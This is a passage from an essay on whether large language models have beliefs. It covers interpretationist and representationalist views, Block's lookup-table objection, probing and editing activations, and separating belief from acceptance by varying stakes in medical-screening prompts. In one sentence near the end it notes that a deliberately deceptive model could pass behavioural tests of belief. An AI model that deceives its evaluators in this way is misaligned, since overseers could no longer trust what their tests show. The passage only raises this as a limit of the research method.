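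An interpretationist can attribute beliefs to a system despite considerable incoherence, and requiring perfect coherence would rule out almost all such attributions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether estimated degrees of belief met four conditions exactly, and at most 0.206 percent of the pairs tested for any model and subject did. The interpretationist's test is whether attributing a belief still helps to predict what the system does. In Smolin and Wilder's tests it did for capable models, though those tests didn't involve combining several uncertain claims, where incoherence would make predictions least reliable.

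### Whether z is anywhere in the network

A chair's centre of gravity predicts when the chair will tip over, even if there is no wood at that point. Similarly, z could predict a model's answers without matching any activation. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether beliefs require a particular kind of internal state.

No single activation could have produced all 16 answers, because the model received the prompts separately and was told to write out its reasoning before each answer. At most, the model might compute a similar state each time it reads about the same patient. It might instead compute each answer differently, with the answers agreeing because they all depend on the same patient's age and blood pressure.

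There is some reason to expect a common state. Wilder mentions theoretical results according to which agents that perform well enough across many environments and goals must internally track certain features of how those environments work. Researchers could look for such a state in the open models that Smolin and Wilder used, by training a probe to predict z and then changing the activation it reads. If that activation plays the role of z, one type of edit should shift the screening decision, the bet and the reported probability together, each by about as much as the fitted rule predicts. If only the bet changed, z would be summarising several states. A representationalist would then doubt that the model has one belief about the patient, while an interpretationist would have no new reason to doubt it.

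### A table with the same answers

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Programmers list everything a person could type in an hour-long conversation and write a sensible reply at each point. The machine talks as sensibly as the programmers, but only by finding the conversation so far in the list and printing the reply written for it.

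Block was writing about intelligence, but the objection applies to belief too. A table with 24,000 entries, one for each combination of prompt and case, could reproduce all of a model's answers in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, and so get the same concordance. A larger table could cover every patient anyone might describe.

Someone who thinks that belief requires an inner state would say that the table has no beliefs about any patient, because no part of it both represents the patient as ill and is used to produce several answers. Each entry is separate, so changing the reply about the bet leaves the replies about screening and probability the same. An interpretationist can accept that the table has beliefs, or say that its answers express the beliefs of whoever filled it in. She can also require that behaviour come from the right kind of process, but then behaviour alone no longer settles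 what a system believes.

Nobody could build the full table, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't answer Block, because his point is about what intelligence is, whether or not such a machine could exist. But a real language model with a few billion weights can't store a separate answer for every possible patient either. If it answers consistently about patients it has never encountered, it must compute at least part of each answer from something more general. That makes a shared inner state more likely but doesn't show what that state is.

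### Why interpretability needs behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers can't identify a belief from activations alone. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A builder may plan on the assumption that the timber will arrive late, even though she expects it on time, because a delay would be expensive. Acceptance can vary with the stakes, whereas belief should depend on the evidence.

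A probe may be unable to tell a belief from an accepted claim, because both can affect what a model writes, fit with its other assumptions and turn up in many subjects. Friedman and Duede therefore think researchers must vary the stakes and the evidence separately and watch how the system responds. They also recommend varying the instructions, the available tools and the earlier conversation.

Giving the same answer every time a question is repeated does not show that a model will keep that answer when the context changes. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding interfering context reduced the model's accuracy on these questions to 33.8 percent.

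Friedman and Duede compare interpretability to neuroscience, using the example of fish that produce weak electric fields to find objects in the dark. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised that prey produce much more localised signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they tested localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

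The argument doesn't make internal evidence unnecessary, and Friedman and Duede don't claim that it does. Intervention experiments already depend on behaviour, but a deliberate deceiver could pass Yamin and colleagues' behavioural tests.

A researcher could use Smolin and Wilder's prompts to combine the two kinds of evidence. Treating a missed case of kidney disease as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary test, instead of twice as bad, lowers the threshold for screening from a 33.3 percent chance of disease to 5 percent, but provides no evidence about whether the patient is ill. If an activation that seems to represent the chance of disease stays the same while the decision changes, it is behaving like a belief. If it rises when a missed case is treated as worse, the model may only be accepting that the patient is ill, as the builder accepts that the timber will be late.
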